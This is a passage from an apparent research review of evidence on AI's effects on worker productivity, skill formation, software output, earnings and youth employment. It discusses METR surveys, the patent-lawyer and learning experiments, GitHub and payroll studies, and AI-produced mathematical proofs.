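Answers to the first and third questions should match. Without AI, someone who would have needed two months to do one month's work would have produced about half the value in a month. But the answers differed noticeably, which suggests that people work out a figure when asked rather than already having a definite one in mind.

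Respondents also estimated that AI made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025 and twice as valuable in March 2026, and they expected 2.5 times in March 2027. The 2025 estimate is for the same period in which METR's first experiment measured a slowdown. The experiment is a good reason to doubt respondents' memory of that period, although both results could be true, since the experiment studied different people and measured speed rather than value.

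METR's staff reported smaller gains in value than any other group in the survey. They may have known about the first experiment and corrected their estimates towards the truth. Or they may have corrected too far, or AI may help less with the work they do. METR leans slightly towards the first explanation. What people have read about AI seems to affect what they report about their own work.

The survey's respondents may also be unrepresentative, because only about 2% of the people METR emailed took part, and those with strong views on AI may have been more willing to. METR looked closely at seven people who claimed at least a tenfold gain in value on two or more questions. It could examine the public work of two of them and concluded that both had overstated their gains.

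### Can records replace people's estimates?

If people can't say how long their work would have taken without AI, an AI model might estimate it from a record of what they did. METR tried this with 5,305 records of Claude Code sessions by seven of its technical staff in January 2026. A model read a summary of each session and estimated how long an experienced engineer would have needed to do the successful parts without AI. METR then compared this estimate with the time the person had spent.

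The calculated speedups ranged from about 1.5 times as fast for one person to 13 times for another. The person with the largest speedup averaged more than two main agents running at once, while the others mostly had one. This time, the staff's own estimates were lower than the calculated speedups.

The staff may not have underestimated their gains, though. When METR checked the model's estimates of how long tasks would take without AI against 34 human estimates, the model's were usually longer. The model also sometimes counted a task as a success when the user had given up. METR therefore treats the results as a rough upper limit. The check was also partly circular, because it relied on human estimates, and people seem to misjudge how long tasks would take without AI.

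Such records also cover only the work that people chose to do with AI. A researcher might spend four hours programming with AI at four times her normal speed, and four hours in meetings that AI doesn't affect. Without AI, the programming would have taken 16 hours and the meetings four, so she does 20 hours' work in eight. Her day is 2.5 times as productive, though she might truthfully say that AI makes her four times as fast.

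### Which questions users can answer

Users are a good source on what they do with AI and where it fails, and they may know about uses that other records miss. *Snippets from the Anthropic Economic Index June 2026 report* found that people said AI could do a larger share of their work than Anthropic's usage-based measure for their occupation suggested. The gap could come from uses the measure misses or from people overestimating AI, and a survey alone can't show which.

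People can also reliably report whether they want to keep using AI. The programmers who turned down paid work without AI clearly valued it. The median respondent in METR's survey said they would give up 29% of their salary to keep their AI tools for a month, though METR considers this weak evidence. But wanting to keep a tool doesn't prove that it saves time. Many participants in the first experiment kept using Cursor even though AI had slowed them down, perhaps because it made their day less tiring.

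Users are less able to notice problems that AI creates for their colleagues. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on programming with AI, describes data from the software company Faros on 22,000 developers in 4,000 teams. By May 2026, individual developers were still producing more with AI, but code review time, bugs per developer and failures per batch of code had all grown several times faster than output. A programmer could be right that she finishes her part sooner with AI, even if a colleague spends longer checking it.

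METR suggests asking managers and productivity researchers about the gains from AI, since they may judge them less personally. It would also like to ask people what they would pay to keep their AI tools, then take the tools away from a randomly chosen group for a month. People tend to think harder about a price they might really have to pay.

A single user could run a similar test by listing 20 tasks, tossing a coin to decide which ones to do without AI, and timing them all. If her times varied about as much as those in METR's first experiment, 20 tasks would probably be enough to confirm that she is three times as fast with AI, but would be far too few to detect the 20% time saving that the 16 programmers believed they had made.

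## Does working with AI make people more skilled or less?

Time savings, even when measured correctly, don't show whether a user's skill has grown. Suppose a trainee accountant used to need four hours for a tax return and now needs one with AI. She may understand tax better, or the AI may be doing the part she never learned. The return would look the same either way, so her employer would have to ask her to prepare one without AI to find out.

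Psychologists distinguish performance, which is how well people do during practice, from learning, which is the change that lasts. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (Fan, 2026) explains that one can rise without the other. Practice that feels hard, such as recalling an answer instead of looking it up, often worsens results at first but improves them later. AI can remove much of that difficulty.

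*How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) reports a logic-puzzle experiment in which people did worse without AI than their earlier results with it suggested. In the last round, when nobody had AI, those who had asked for its help earlier solved 3.42 items a minute, compared with 3.86 for those who had not. But participants chose whether to ask for help, so those who did may have been weaker at the puzzles from the start.

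Whether beginners learn from working with AI or only perform better while using it affects who will benefit from AI later. If they learn to direct AI and correct its mistakes, their early gains could carry over to harder work. Otherwise, a beginner could use AI to produce drafts as good as an expert's this year and still be unable to supervise it on a difficult case in five years.

### Three months with patent lawyers

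A patent's claims define what it protects, and lawyers usually need years of practice under senior colleagues to write claims that hold up in court. *Does AI Assistance Enhance or Erode Expertise?* (Autor, Rodchenko and colleagues, 2026) followed 133 patent lawyers at 11 American firms for three months to see whether using AI changed what they could do without it.

*Google과 NBER이 공개한 특허변호사 133명과 AI의 협업 실험 결과* (Park, 2026), a Korean summary of the paper, describes the design. The researchers invited 24 firms that regularly do patent work for Google, and 11 took part. They randomly chose 90 of the lawyers to use InFlow, an unreleased Google tool that could rewrite passages, add text, comment on drafts and look for inconsistencies. The other 43 kept their usual legal software and received no generative AI tool.

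The lawyers drafted part of a patent from an inventor's notes and drawings after about 10 days and again after about 90. Only the first group could use AI for these drafts. At the end, everyone also corrected a draft full of errors without AI. Patent lawyers often check each other's work like this, looking for words such as "must" and "essential" that can needlessly narrow a patent. Two lawyers from a separate firm graded each submission without knowing who had used AI.

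| Task | Who could use AI | Completed by lawyers without the tool | Completed by lawyers with the tool | Effect of having the tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Draft after 10 days | Lawyers with the tool | 35 | 70 | +0.34 SD |
| Draft after 90 days | Lawyers with the tool | 31 | 67 | +0.38 SD |
| Review after 90 days | Nobody | 29 | 62 | Seniors +0.45 SD, juniors no average gain |

Google Research's *Does better work always mean better workers?* reports that AI improved juniors' drafts more than those of seniors, who had at least seven years of experience. But only seniors did better on average in the review, while juniors who had used the tool had more strong scores and more low ones. Autor called AI "a performance equalizer, but a skill-disequalizer" in written answers for *The economist behind the ‘China shock’ says AI is a paradoxical ‘skill-disequalizer’* (Lichtenberg, 2026).

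His explanation is that only people who already understood the work could turn their experience with AI into skill. When the tool broadens a claim, a senior lawyer can judge whether the broader version would hold up in court, while a junior may just accept it. The wider spread suggests that some juniors learned from the tool and others let it do the work they needed to practice.

However, only 24 juniors completed the review, 17 who had used AI for three months and seven who had not. With groups this small, the standard error of the difference between them is roughly 0.45 SD, as large as the seniors' gain. AI may therefore have either helped or harmed the average junior, and the trial cannot firmly establish that it affected juniors and seniors differently.

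Before the review, 33% of the people without the tool and 31% of those with it dropped out, though the kinds of people who left may have differed between the two groups.

The seniors' gain may also have other explanations. The lawyers had a total of four hours for the second draft and the review, so those who drafted faster with AI may have had more time for the review. An AI model had written the faulty draft they reviewed, so three months of correcting AI text may have been especially good practice for this particular task. The trial's registration, *AI & Expertise research with patent lawyers* (Autor, 2025), included a review in both rounds, but the lawyers did one only at the end. The comparison between groups is still valid, but without a first review we can't tell how much any one lawyer improved.

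Google ran the study, paid its direct costs and supplied the tool. Six of the seven authors work at Google, and Autor is a visiting fellow there. According to the registration, the AI group was twice as large as the other partly because of Google's "user acquisition goals". These interests are a reason for caution about the better drafts and the seniors' gain, but less of a reason to doubt the result for juniors, which does not favor the tool.

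### Explanations and finished answers

In a smaller trial at Anthropic, Shen and Tamkin (2026) asked 52 software developers to learn a Python library (a collection of ready-made code) that was new to them, and gave a randomly chosen group an AI assistant. On a quiz afterwards, those with the assistant scored 17% lower. The difference was 0.74 standard deviations, which would put the average developer who had used AI at about the 23rd percentile of those who had not. According to Fan, the AI group did not finish clearly faster either, so on average they learned less and gained little in return.

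Shen and Tamkin then used screen recordings to sort the developers who had access to AI into six patterns of use. In three, people kept thinking about the code, for instance by asking for explanations, and still learned the library. Developers who had AI write or debug their code scored far lower, though those who delegated everything saved some time.

But the developers chose how to use the assistant, and someone curious enough to ask for explanations might have learned more without AI too. Bastani and colleagues (2025) instead randomly assigned the kind of help students got, in a trial with about a thousand high-school students practising mathematics. The table compares the students who had AI help with those who had none.

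| Kind of help | Practice problems with AI | Exam without AI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 as an ordinary chatbot | 48% better | 17% worse |
| GPT-4 with instructions to give hints instead of solutions | 127% better | No clear difference |

This is strong evidence that the design of an AI tool affects what people learn from it. Hints seem to have prevented the harm, but students did not clearly learn more with hints than from ordinary practice.

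Fan also summarises experiments with conflicting average effects. Across trials with 1,222 people, Liu and colleagues (2026) found that AI lowered later unaided performance by about 0.42 SD, mainly among those who asked it for solutions. In an experiment with 211 people, Contractor and Reyes (2026) found that an AI assistant raised unaided test scores by 0.27 SD, and most of the gain remained a week later. People who had asked it to explain ideas gained most, while those who had used it to write text lost their gains when they no longer had it. Here too, people chose how to use the AI, so differences between these groups may not be due to how they used it.

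### Eight years of competitive programming

Experiments rarely last long enough to show how someone becomes an expert. In *When the Scaffold Stays On*, Yao (2026) instead followed 10,419 users of Codeforces, a website where programmers practise and compete, from 2018 to 2025. The site doesn't record who uses AI, so Yao looked for possible signs of it in people's practice: more problems solved at the first attempt, fewer attempts per problem and fewer quick corrections after a failure.

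Among ordinary users, those whose practice fit this pattern more closely after ChatGPT's release improved less. A pattern one standard deviation stronger was associated with a rating gain about 18 points smaller, a difference equal to roughly 6% of the average gain. Codeforces ratings, like chess ratings, measure skill relative to other competitors. Yao found no clear link between the pattern and improvement among users who had reached the finals of either of two international contests that prohibit AI.

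At one of these, the International Collegiate Programming Contest, the relationship seemed to reverse. Among finalists who had started competing after GitHub Copilot appeared, those whose practice had shifted further towards the AI-like pattern did slightly better in the finals. Teams solved 4.8 problems on average, and a shift one standard deviation larger was associated with about 0.16 more.

Yao's explanation is that two kinds of user can have the same practice record. Some let AI replace their practice, while others practise as hard as before and use AI to get more out of it. The first kind rarely survive qualifying rounds without AI, so most finalists are the second kind.

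That would also explain the spread among junior lawyers, but the evidence for it is thin. AI may not have caused the pattern. Users who had joined shortly before Copilot's launch practised in much the same way at the same stage of their careers, and the change between generations was largest on hard problems, where AI was least likely to give a correct first answer. The positive result at the finals comes from only 67 contestants, and teammates share a score. The difference between ordinary users and finalists also depends on which finalists stayed active on Codeforces, and Yao calls this difference only suggestive.

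### A case where AI taught better than practice

In a writing experiment reported in *Coach not crutch* (Lira, 2025), practising with AI taught people more than practising alone. Lira also asked 150 people to predict the result, and 65% thought that practising alone would teach more.

In one experiment, 2,238 people rewrote a bad cover letter and took a short lesson on five principles of clear writing. They were then randomly assigned to practise on another letter with an AI tool that instantly rewrote text to follow the principles, to practise alone, or not to practise. Finally, everyone rewrote a new letter without AI. Those who had practised with AI scored 0.38 standard deviations higher than those who had practised alone, although they had typed only about a quarter as much. Their lead was just as large a day later.

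Another experiment compared the tool with 49 professional editors, who averaged 25 years' experience and sent each participant personal revisions and comments. People who had practised with AI scored 0.20 standard deviations higher on the final test than people with an editor. In the last experiment, participants who only read an AI-written cover letter improved as much as those who practised with the tool. Lira's explanation is that AI can teach by example.

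The scores came from GPT-4o, which graded the letters on the same five principles that the tool applied. Human judges, who read pairs of letters and chose the one more likely to win an interview, saw smaller differences. In the first experiment, letters from people who had practised with AI won 54% of the time, against 50% for people who had practised alone. In the comparison with editors, both groups' letters won 51% of the time. AI probably did teach people to write better letters, but there is weaker support for the claim that it taught them more than an experienced editor did.

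People who practised alone wrote no better a day later than people who had not practised at all, so practising alone was also a low standard to beat. Someone who rewrites a letter alone gets no sign of whether the new version is better, whereas a developer who writes a program alone sees it fail and has to find out why. AI may therefore harm learning most where people learn the most from practising without it.

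### What separates these cases?

Prior knowledge seems to have helped the patent lawyers, but people can learn from AI without it. In Lira's experiments, weak and strong writers benefited about equally. Experience also doesn't reliably protect a skill. Scientific American describes a study of Polish doctors who had each performed at least 2,000 colonoscopies before they received an AI system that points out precancerous growths during the examination. In the three months before it arrived, they found at least one growth in 28.4% of colonoscopies. In the three months afterwards, they found at least one in 22.4% of the colonoscopies they performed without AI. The doctors may have lost some of the habit of searching for themselves, though other things, such as the mix of patients, may also have changed.

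Bastani and colleagues provide stronger evidence that the way people use AI matters, because they randomly assigned people to different ways of using it. People can also learn from finished answers, as they did from the letters that Lira's tool supplied. A reader can see in a good letter that the sentences are short and the request comes early. It is much harder to tell from a working program why its author wrote it that way. Holding back answers can also go too far. In a semester-long trial that Fan summarises, students who received only questions to reflect on revised their work much less often than students who received direct suggestions.

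Whether people still attempt the work themselves could explain more of the results than either of these. Yao cites chess computers, which raised players' ratings by about 11 points a year, mostly among weaker players. The computer replaced the opponent, so players still had to find their own moves. The call-centre workers who stayed fast during outages had still run their own conversations, and the Argentine participants who did well afterwards had worked hard on the task as well as using AI. By contrast, the consultants who wrote programs with GPT-4 knew no more data science afterwards than their colleagues.

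Lira's participants are an exception even to this explanation, since they learned from an example without attempting anything. Copying the features of a good letter may be enough for a skill that someone can improve in minutes, but probably not for one that takes years. The explanation also remains unproven because, as Fan points out, no experiment has directly assigned how much of the thinking people do themselves.

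People may also have little reason to do the thinking themselves. Ma and colleagues found that people who worked in ways that preserved their understanding tended to finish less of the task, and employers usually pay for finished work. *The Capability Transfer* (2026) argues that when AI advice is usually right, it is rational to follow it in every decision, even though doing so removes the practice that would make someone an expert.

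### Is the skill still worth having?

Losing a skill matters less if people no longer need it. For example, most people can't find a square root by hand and don't miss being able to. Patent drafting may be becoming another such skill. Law360's *Tech In-House Attys Say AI Rivals Humans At Writing Patents* reports that current and former lawyers for Google and Meta told a conference that experienced attorneys often prefer AI-drafted patents in blind tests.

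Where AI is reliable and always available, losing a routine skill may do little harm. But where it is unreliable, someone still has to catch its errors, and the law may hold a person responsible for them. Nordqvist (2026) notes in *AI improved patent drafts, but lasting skill gains depended on experience* that US Patent and Trademark Office guidance requires lawyers to check what they submit, even if AI wrote it. A lawyer who never again drafts a patent from scratch might still have to recognise a claim that would fail in court. The review without AI tested a similar ability, so the juniors' result is a concern even if lawyers stop drafting by hand.

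Until now, lawyers have learned to review patents largely by drafting them. If that remains the best way to learn, firms have a reason to let juniors draft some patents without AI even when the AI's version would be better. If juniors can learn just as well by correcting faulty drafts, firms could train them that way instead. The patent trial compared lawyers with and without a drafting tool, so it did not test which kind of training works better. Better AI may also take over more of the reviewing, which would make that skill less valuable.

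Brookings' *Borrowed expertise* warns that AI could quietly remove the conditions in which a generation builds expertise. Fan is more cautious, because the studies that test people without AI are small and the large records of AI use contain almost no such tests. The senior lawyers in the patent trial had practised for at least about four years before ChatGPT existed. Three months of data cannot show whether someone who starts with AI will have the same judgement after seven years in the job.

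## Do gains on tasks show up in firms, jobs and the economy?

A patent lawyer who drafts twice as fast with AI doesn't necessarily produce twice as many patents for her firm. Inventors may not bring her enough inventions, or a senior colleague may still take as long to check each draft. If she fills the time she saves with other work, that work may be worth less than the patents.

### Three ways to measure one engineer's gain

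METR illustrates the problem with an engineer who works eight hours a day. Before AI, a document and a code change each take her an hour, and she completes four of each. AI then halves the time for a code change but doesn't help with documents. She still spends half her day on each kind of work, so she now produces four documents and eight code changes.

| Measure | Question | Calculation | Gain |
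|---|---|---|---|
| Old tasks | How much faster could she do her old day's work with AI? | 8 hours ÷ 6 hours | +33% |
| Value | How much more is her day's work worth? | √(4 × 8) ÷ √(4 × 4) | +41% |
| New tasks | How much longer would her new day's work take without AI? | 12 hours ÷ 8 hours | +50% |

The estimated gain in value assumes that the value of the work is the square root of the product of the number of documents and the number of code changes. Under this formula, each kind of work is worth more when there is more of the other, and an engineer who wrote only code would produce no value.

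The figure for old tasks is the lowest because it leaves out the extra code changes she makes now that each takes less time. The figure for new tasks is the highest because it counts all eight code changes at the hour each used to take, although she chose to make only four when they took that long. The value gain lies between the two, provided that people divide their time sensibly and know where AI helps them. METR's first experiment with programmers showed that people can be wrong about where AI helps them.

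The three figures differ more as AI gets faster. If a code change used to take five hours and now takes one, the gains are 67% on old tasks, 124% in value and 200% on new tasks. Two people could therefore correctly report that AI had made the same engineer 1.7 times or three times as productive, depending on which tasks they measured.

The gap between time saved and value gained is widest for what Cunningham and Whitfill (2026), in *Formal Uplift*, call "Cadillac tasks", which people would never have done when they took longer but do often once AI makes them quick. One of the two researchers began building personal apps with Claude Code. Each app took minutes instead of the months he would have needed without AI. But he had built almost none before, so the apps can't have been worth months of work to him. Cunningham and Whitfill think such tasks partly explain why many workers feel several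 times as productive while economic growth remains modest.

Real programming records show the same problem. Epoch AI studied 41 core contributors to the public code of Codex, OpenAI's programming agent. Three AI models estimated how long each contribution would have taken an experienced engineer without AI. By these estimates, on 8% of their working days in the second quarter of 2026, contributors produced work that would have taken more than 24 hours, up from 2% a year earlier. Epoch AI treats the estimates as an upper limit on the time saved, because without AI the engineers would have built less or built it differently. The estimates are also rough, since the highest of the three was 2.5 times the lowest for a typical contribution.

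### From one task to the whole economy

The gain in total output from speeding up one task also depends on whether doing more of that task can make up for doing less of others. In *LLM Time-Saving and Demand Theory*, Cunningham (2026) calculated the effect of AI making a tenth of someone's work five times as fast.

| Can the faster work replace the rest? | Increase in output |
|---|---|
| Not at all | 8.7% |
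| With difficulty | 12% |
| To a moderate degree, so that people keep dividing their time as before | 17.5% |
| Fairly easily | 40% |
| Completely | 400% |

The first row is Amdahl's law, in which the slow work limits the overall speedup. In the last row, the person spends the whole day on the task that AI has made five times as fast.

Economists often avoid this uncertainty by using Hulten's theorem. According to the theorem, when part of an economy becomes slightly more productive, total output rises by roughly that part's share of the economy times its improvement. If a tenth of all work becomes 1% more productive, output rises by about 0.1%, and how easily one task can replace another hardly matters. For a large improvement it matters a great deal, as the table shows. Economists who still apply the theorem to large improvements usually multiply the share by the natural logarithm of the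 speedup, which amounts to assuming the table's middle row.

Anthropic used this method to estimate what its Claude models could do for the American economy. For each of 100,000 conversations, Claude estimated how long the task would take a professional without AI and how long it had taken with AI. The average estimated time saving was about 80%, a fivefold speedup. According to METR, the tasks for which people regularly use Claude make up around 11% of American work, weighted by wages. The productivity gain is then 0.11 × ln 5, or about 18%. Over ten years, that is the 1.8% a year that Anthropic reported.

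Anthropic did not present this as a forecast. The calculation assumes that the whole economy adopts AI within ten years and that AI doesn't improve in the meantime. It also leaves out any time people spend checking or correcting the work after they close the chat.

METR's more basic objection is that the fivefold speedup comes from the particular jobs people brought to Claude, while the 11% covers whole categories of work. Suppose an office manager gives Claude her routine memos and writes the delicate ones herself. Claude may write the routine memos five times as fast, but the calculation applies that speedup to every memo. People may also use Claude for memos they would not have written before. In the extreme case, a huge speedup on the sampled jobs could add almost no value.

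The Decoder reports that Anthropic has since cut its own estimate by about half to account for Claude's failures. When requests came from other software, Claude succeeded at roughly 60% of tasks that would take a person less than an hour and 45% of those that would take more than five hours.

### Eight times as much code

According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, a typical engineer at the company added eight times as much code per day to its software in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Claude wrote more than 80% of the new code in May. The company says the eightfold rise almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, because it measures the quantity of code and not its quality.

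Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, estimated how much more research such a rise in code would produce. His simplest formula is *U* = *M*^*β*, where *M* is the factor by which code increases, *β* is the share of their time that researchers spent on coding before AI, and *U* is the factor by which their total research output increases. If researchers spent half their time on coding, eight times as much code would give 8^0.5, or about 2.8, times as much research.

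This is the same reasoning as in the example of the engineer whose code doubled and whose value rose by a factor of 2^0.5, or 1.41. The answer depends heavily on *β*, and with Narayanan's estimate of about a third, Kwa's estimate would fall from 2.8 to about 2. The formula also assumes that AI helps only with code. If AI also made the other work 1.3 times as productive, Kwa's estimate would rise from 2.8 to 3.2.

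Kwa's estimate hardly depends on whether code can replace other work. It stays between 2.75 and 2.91 whether other work is a severe bottleneck or code can replace it fairly easily. In the first case, researchers move their time away from coding. They could then produce eight times as much code only if AI made coding about 23 times as fast, which would free a lot of time for the other work. In the second, they spend most of the day coding, and AI needs to make it only about five times as fast for them to produce that much code.

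The larger uncertainty is whether a line of code is worth as much as it used to be, and Kwa discusses two reasons why it may not be:

- **Wordy code.** AI may use more lines to do the same thing. In METR's first experiment, ten of the programmers wrote somewhere between 1.2 and 2.6 times as much code per task when they could use AI. If Anthropic's code is now 1.8 times as long as it needs to be, the real increase is about 4.4-fold, and the simple formula gives 2.1.
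- **Barely useful code.** Researchers may have AI write programs that they would never have written by hand. Kwa's examples from METR include a chart of how all the tasks in a project depend on each other. When he assumes that AI speeds up unimportant code much more than important code, the estimate falls to between 2.3 and 2.7.

Researchers may also write more code because it has become more fun. Kwa's overall guess is about 2.5, but others at METR disagree.

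Even if he is right, Anthropic's AI models would not improve 2.5 times as fast, because progress also depends on computing power. Kwa cites a suggestion by Ryan Greenblatt, another AI researcher, which implies that 2.8 times as much output per researcher would lead to about 1.8 times as much overall progress. That is compatible with Anthropic's statement in April 2026 that AI had not come close to doubling the pace of its progress.

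### Far more code, slightly more software

Much of the new code seems not to reach anyone outside the team. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, where programmers store and share code. They compared developers who adopted AI tools with similar developers who had been about equally active a year earlier. The table adds together the effects of three generations of tools, from those that complete a line of code to agents that work on their own.

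| Output | Compared with the level before AI |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests (changes submitted for review) | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases of finished versions | 1.3 times |

Demirer and colleagues attribute the decline to the human work that remains at each stage: reviewing changes, combining them and deciding when a version is ready. They estimate that extra code is a very poor substitute for this work, so reviewers become the bottleneck. In MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity*, Demirer says developers report doing in minutes what used to take a day. That can be true of writing code even if the next release comes out only slightly sooner.

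Developers chose when to start using AI, and they may have started just as they got busier. To check, the researchers looked at two products without AI. A paid GitHub subscription had no lasting effect on commits, but commits rose by a lasting 23% after developers adopted Docker, a tool for packaging software. A bias of that size would matter little for commits, which nearly tripled after developers adopted AI. If it also affected releases, it could explain much of their 30% increase.

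App stores provide a separate test. The number of new apps has grown since mid-2025, quickly in Apple's App Store and hardly at all on SourceForge, an older download site. But total use of new apps in their first three months did not rise in any of the four marketplaces studied, and a growing share of apps failed to find even a modest audience. The extra apps may be poor, or people may not have discovered them yet. The data also exclude software that companies build for their own use, where AI could save money.

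The least active developers gained most in percentage terms. With agents that work alongside the programmer, the least active quarter made 217% more commits, and the most active quarter made 62% more. But the least active quarter had averaged only 0.4 commits a week, and the most active about 21, so the gains were roughly 1 extra commit a week for the least active and 13 for the most active. The least active developers aren't necessarily beginners, since an expert may use GitHub only occasionally.

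### Earnings and productivity statistics

Denmark has some of the best data on whether AI changes what people earn. *Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2026) combines surveys of AI use with official records of pay and working hours. The surveys covered 25,000 workers in 11 occupations where chatbots are especially useful, including marketing, IT support and teaching. Most employers in these occupations had introduced chatbots in some form, and workers said they benefited.

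Two years after ChatGPT's release, however, Humlum and Vestergaard found no effect on earnings or hours, and could rule out effects larger than 2%. This also held for heavy chatbot users and for people early in their careers. Their work had changed to include new tasks, such as checking AI output. Some users had moved into better-paid occupations, but too few to affect average earnings.

A worker who saves an hour a week may spend it on better work, extra tasks or a longer break, none of which necessarily changes that month's pay. The records end in December 2024, before agents became common, so they can't show how the AI systems of 2026 have affected earnings.

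The American productivity figures are more recent but harder to interpret. In November 2026, the US Bureau of Labor Statistics reported that output per hour in businesses outside farming was 2.1% higher than a year before. Anthropic puts average growth at 2.1% a year since 1947 and 1.8% since 2019. Growth has not obviously accelerated, although we can't tell what it would have been without AI. Factories took decades to benefit fully from electricity, so we can infer little about the long run from the lack of a surge.

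In 2024 the economist Daron Acemoglu forecast that AI would raise total factor productivity by at most about 0.7% over ten years. Total factor productivity measures how much an economy produces from a given amount of labour and capital. Anthropic followed Acemoglu's method, but its original calculation implied a rise of about 1.1% *a year*. *AI Economics* (2026) traces the difference to the assumed gain on each task, which Acemoglu took from controlled experiments. He also assumed that AI would not be worth its cost for some tasks within the decade, while Anthropic assumed that everyone would use it.

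The statistics so far fit Acemoglu's forecast, but they would look much the same if he were moderately wrong, because a gain of 0.07% a year is far too small to detect in national figures. His assumptions are also dated, since the early experiments behind them tested chatbots, and agents can now complete tasks that chatbots could only help with. So his forecast may be too low even if he was right about how gains on tasks add up.

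Anthropic's halved estimate would add roughly 0.9 percentage points a year to growth in output per hour. Added to the average since 2019, that would bring growth to about 2.7% a year, which is above the latest figure. But adoption is still under way, so the gains could arrive later in the decade. The expectations of Anthropic's staff imply 17.1% growth in 2030, which is even further from the current data, though those expectations depend on AI that does not exist today.

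### Fewer openings for young workers

AI could change who gets hired without changing total employment. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, examined records from ADP, which handles payrolls for American employers. Their main sample contains 3.5 to 5 million full-time workers a month, up to June 2026. They divided occupations into fifths by AI exposure, a measure of how many of an occupation's tasks AI could speed up or take over.

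They found no widespread job losses, but young workers in exposed occupations did much worse than others their age. Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment among 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11% in the two most exposed fifths of occupations and grew by about 10% in the other three. Employment in the exposed occupations was therefore 19% lower than if it had kept pace (89% of its 2022 level instead of 110%), up from a 15% shortfall in July 2025. Experienced workers had no comparable gap.

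Companies mostly made this change by hiring fewer young people. Young people who already had jobs in exposed occupations were no more likely than before to leave or lose them. The decline was concentrated in occupations where people use Claude mainly to do tasks for them. In occupations where people use it mainly to learn or improve their own work, the evidence for young workers is mixed, but employment among workers over 40 grew faster.

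These patterns could have other causes. The table shows how Brynjolfsson and colleagues tested the main ones by comparing employment growth in the most and least exposed fifths of occupations. Without any adjustment, the gap in growth for young workers is 18 percentage points.

| Other possible cause | Result of the check |
|---|---|
| Higher interest rates since 2022 | The gap stays at 18 points after adjusting for how sensitive each occupation is to interest rates |
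| Too much hiring by technology companies during the pandemic, or a tax change that made software development more expensive | The gap is similar without technology companies or computer occupations |
| Remote work, which may make beginners harder to train | The gap is 15 to 17 points after adjustment |
| Problems specific to jobs for graduates, such as worse schooling during the pandemic | The gap falls to 9 points and could more easily be due to chance |
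| A return to normal after the pandemic | Exposed occupations gained 13 points by mid-2020 and then lost 30, so they fell well below where they started |

The check for education is hard to interpret. AI is good at the kind of knowledge people learn from textbooks, so adjusting for education may remove part of AI's own effect. The role of remote work is also still in dispute. Lambert and Schindler used online profiles and job advertisements and found that remote work explains considerably more of the pattern.

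National data raise a further doubt. Between 2022 and 2024, the gap for young workers was 13 points in the payroll records but only 2 points, and possibly zero, in the American Community Survey, a large government survey. The payroll sample overrepresents large companies and exposed occupations. Young people may have found similar jobs at small or new companies that it misses. Brynjolfsson and colleagues call their findings early warning signs and do not claim that AI caused the decline.

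In *Generative AI as Seniority-Biased Technological Change*, Hosseini and Lichtinger (2025) come closer to isolating AI's effect by comparing companies. They used online CVs covering 65 million American workers at more than 280,000 companies. They counted a company as an adopter if it had advertised for someone to build generative AI into its work. By March 2025, 10,433 companies had done so.

Junior employment at adopters and other companies followed parallel trends until the end of 2022. Within the next six quarters, it fell by about 9% at adopters relative to the others. Here too, the main cause was slower hiring. Senior employment showed no similar break in trend. The result held when Hosseini and Lichtinger compared juniors with seniors in the same company, so a shock that affected both groups equally can't explain it.

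The decline began in early 2023, which is suspicious because AI could do much less then than it can now. The two economists suggest that companies stopped hiring for jobs they expected AI to take over soon. If so, managers' beliefs about AI caused the decline, and hiring could recover if those beliefs were too optimistic. But the companies that adopted AI are much larger than the others and may have cut junior jobs for reasons unrelated to AI. The study would also miss companies whose staff use AI but which didn't recruit specifically for it.

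### How beginners can gain most per task and still lose jobs

These findings seem to conflict with the experiments in which AI helped beginners most. Hosseini and Lichtinger reconcile the two by separating three effects on the demand for junior staff. AI takes over some junior tasks completely. It makes juniors faster at their remaining tasks, so a company needs fewer of them for the same amount of work. It may also let juniors take over some tasks from seniors, and only this effect creates junior jobs.

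Suppose an accounting firm prepares 12 tax returns a day. Six juniors sort receipts, six others draft two returns a day each, and four seniors check three returns a day each. AI then becomes able to sort the receipts. It also helps each junior draft three returns a day, a gain of 50%, and makes the seniors 10% faster.

| | Before AI | With AI | With AI and three times as many returns |
|---|---|---|---|
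| Juniors sorting receipts | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Juniors drafting returns | 6 | 4 | 12 |
| Seniors checking returns | 4 | 3.6 | 10.9 |

The juniors gain five times as much per task as the seniors, but the firm now needs four juniors instead of 12, and nearly as many seniors as before. To employ 12 juniors again, it would need three times as many returns and about 11 seniors to check them.

The firm could also let juniors check the simpler returns. Hosseini and Lichtinger found little sign of this in job advertisements. At companies that adopted AI, tasks that AI can do became less common in advertisements for junior jobs, but tasks typical of senior jobs did not replace them.

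The workplace experiments could not have detected this loss, because they compared people who already had the job. The accounting firm can reduce its junior staff without dismissing anyone, by not replacing juniors who leave or are promoted. The juniors who stay become faster, and the loss falls on applicants who never get an interview.

In Autor and Thompson's theory, the remaining juniors should earn more if AI takes over the easier part of their work. Brynjolfsson and colleagues have found little sign of this so far. Base pay for young workers has changed similarly in occupations that are more and less exposed to AI. However, their data exclude bonuses and shares, and pay may still adjust because employers are often slow to change salaries.

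## Does the user's expertise still matter when AI does the whole task?

Calling AI a tool implies a user whose skill shapes the result. Most studies of AI at work involved such a user, because somebody had to ask for the work, check it or finish it. In 2026, AI began to complete some very hard tasks with almost nobody doing these things.

In September 2025 Scott Aaronson, a theoretical computer scientist at the University of Texas at Austin, described how GPT-5 had helped him with a proof. The model's first answer was wrong. He told it how he knew, and after a few rounds it gave him something better. He concluded that AI could help "if you otherwise know what you're doing" (quoted in Willison, 2025). Only a year later, AI was proving famous conjectures without an expert to correct it along the way.

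### A year of proofs

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 722 papers by an internal model on 372 open problems. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI counts 63% of the problems as fully solved and another 27% as solved in special cases. The model had tried about 4,000 problems, according to *Podcast about the Topic* (Aaronson, 2026), so it succeeded on nearly one in ten. Each success took about three hours of the computing available to a paying ChatGPT customer.

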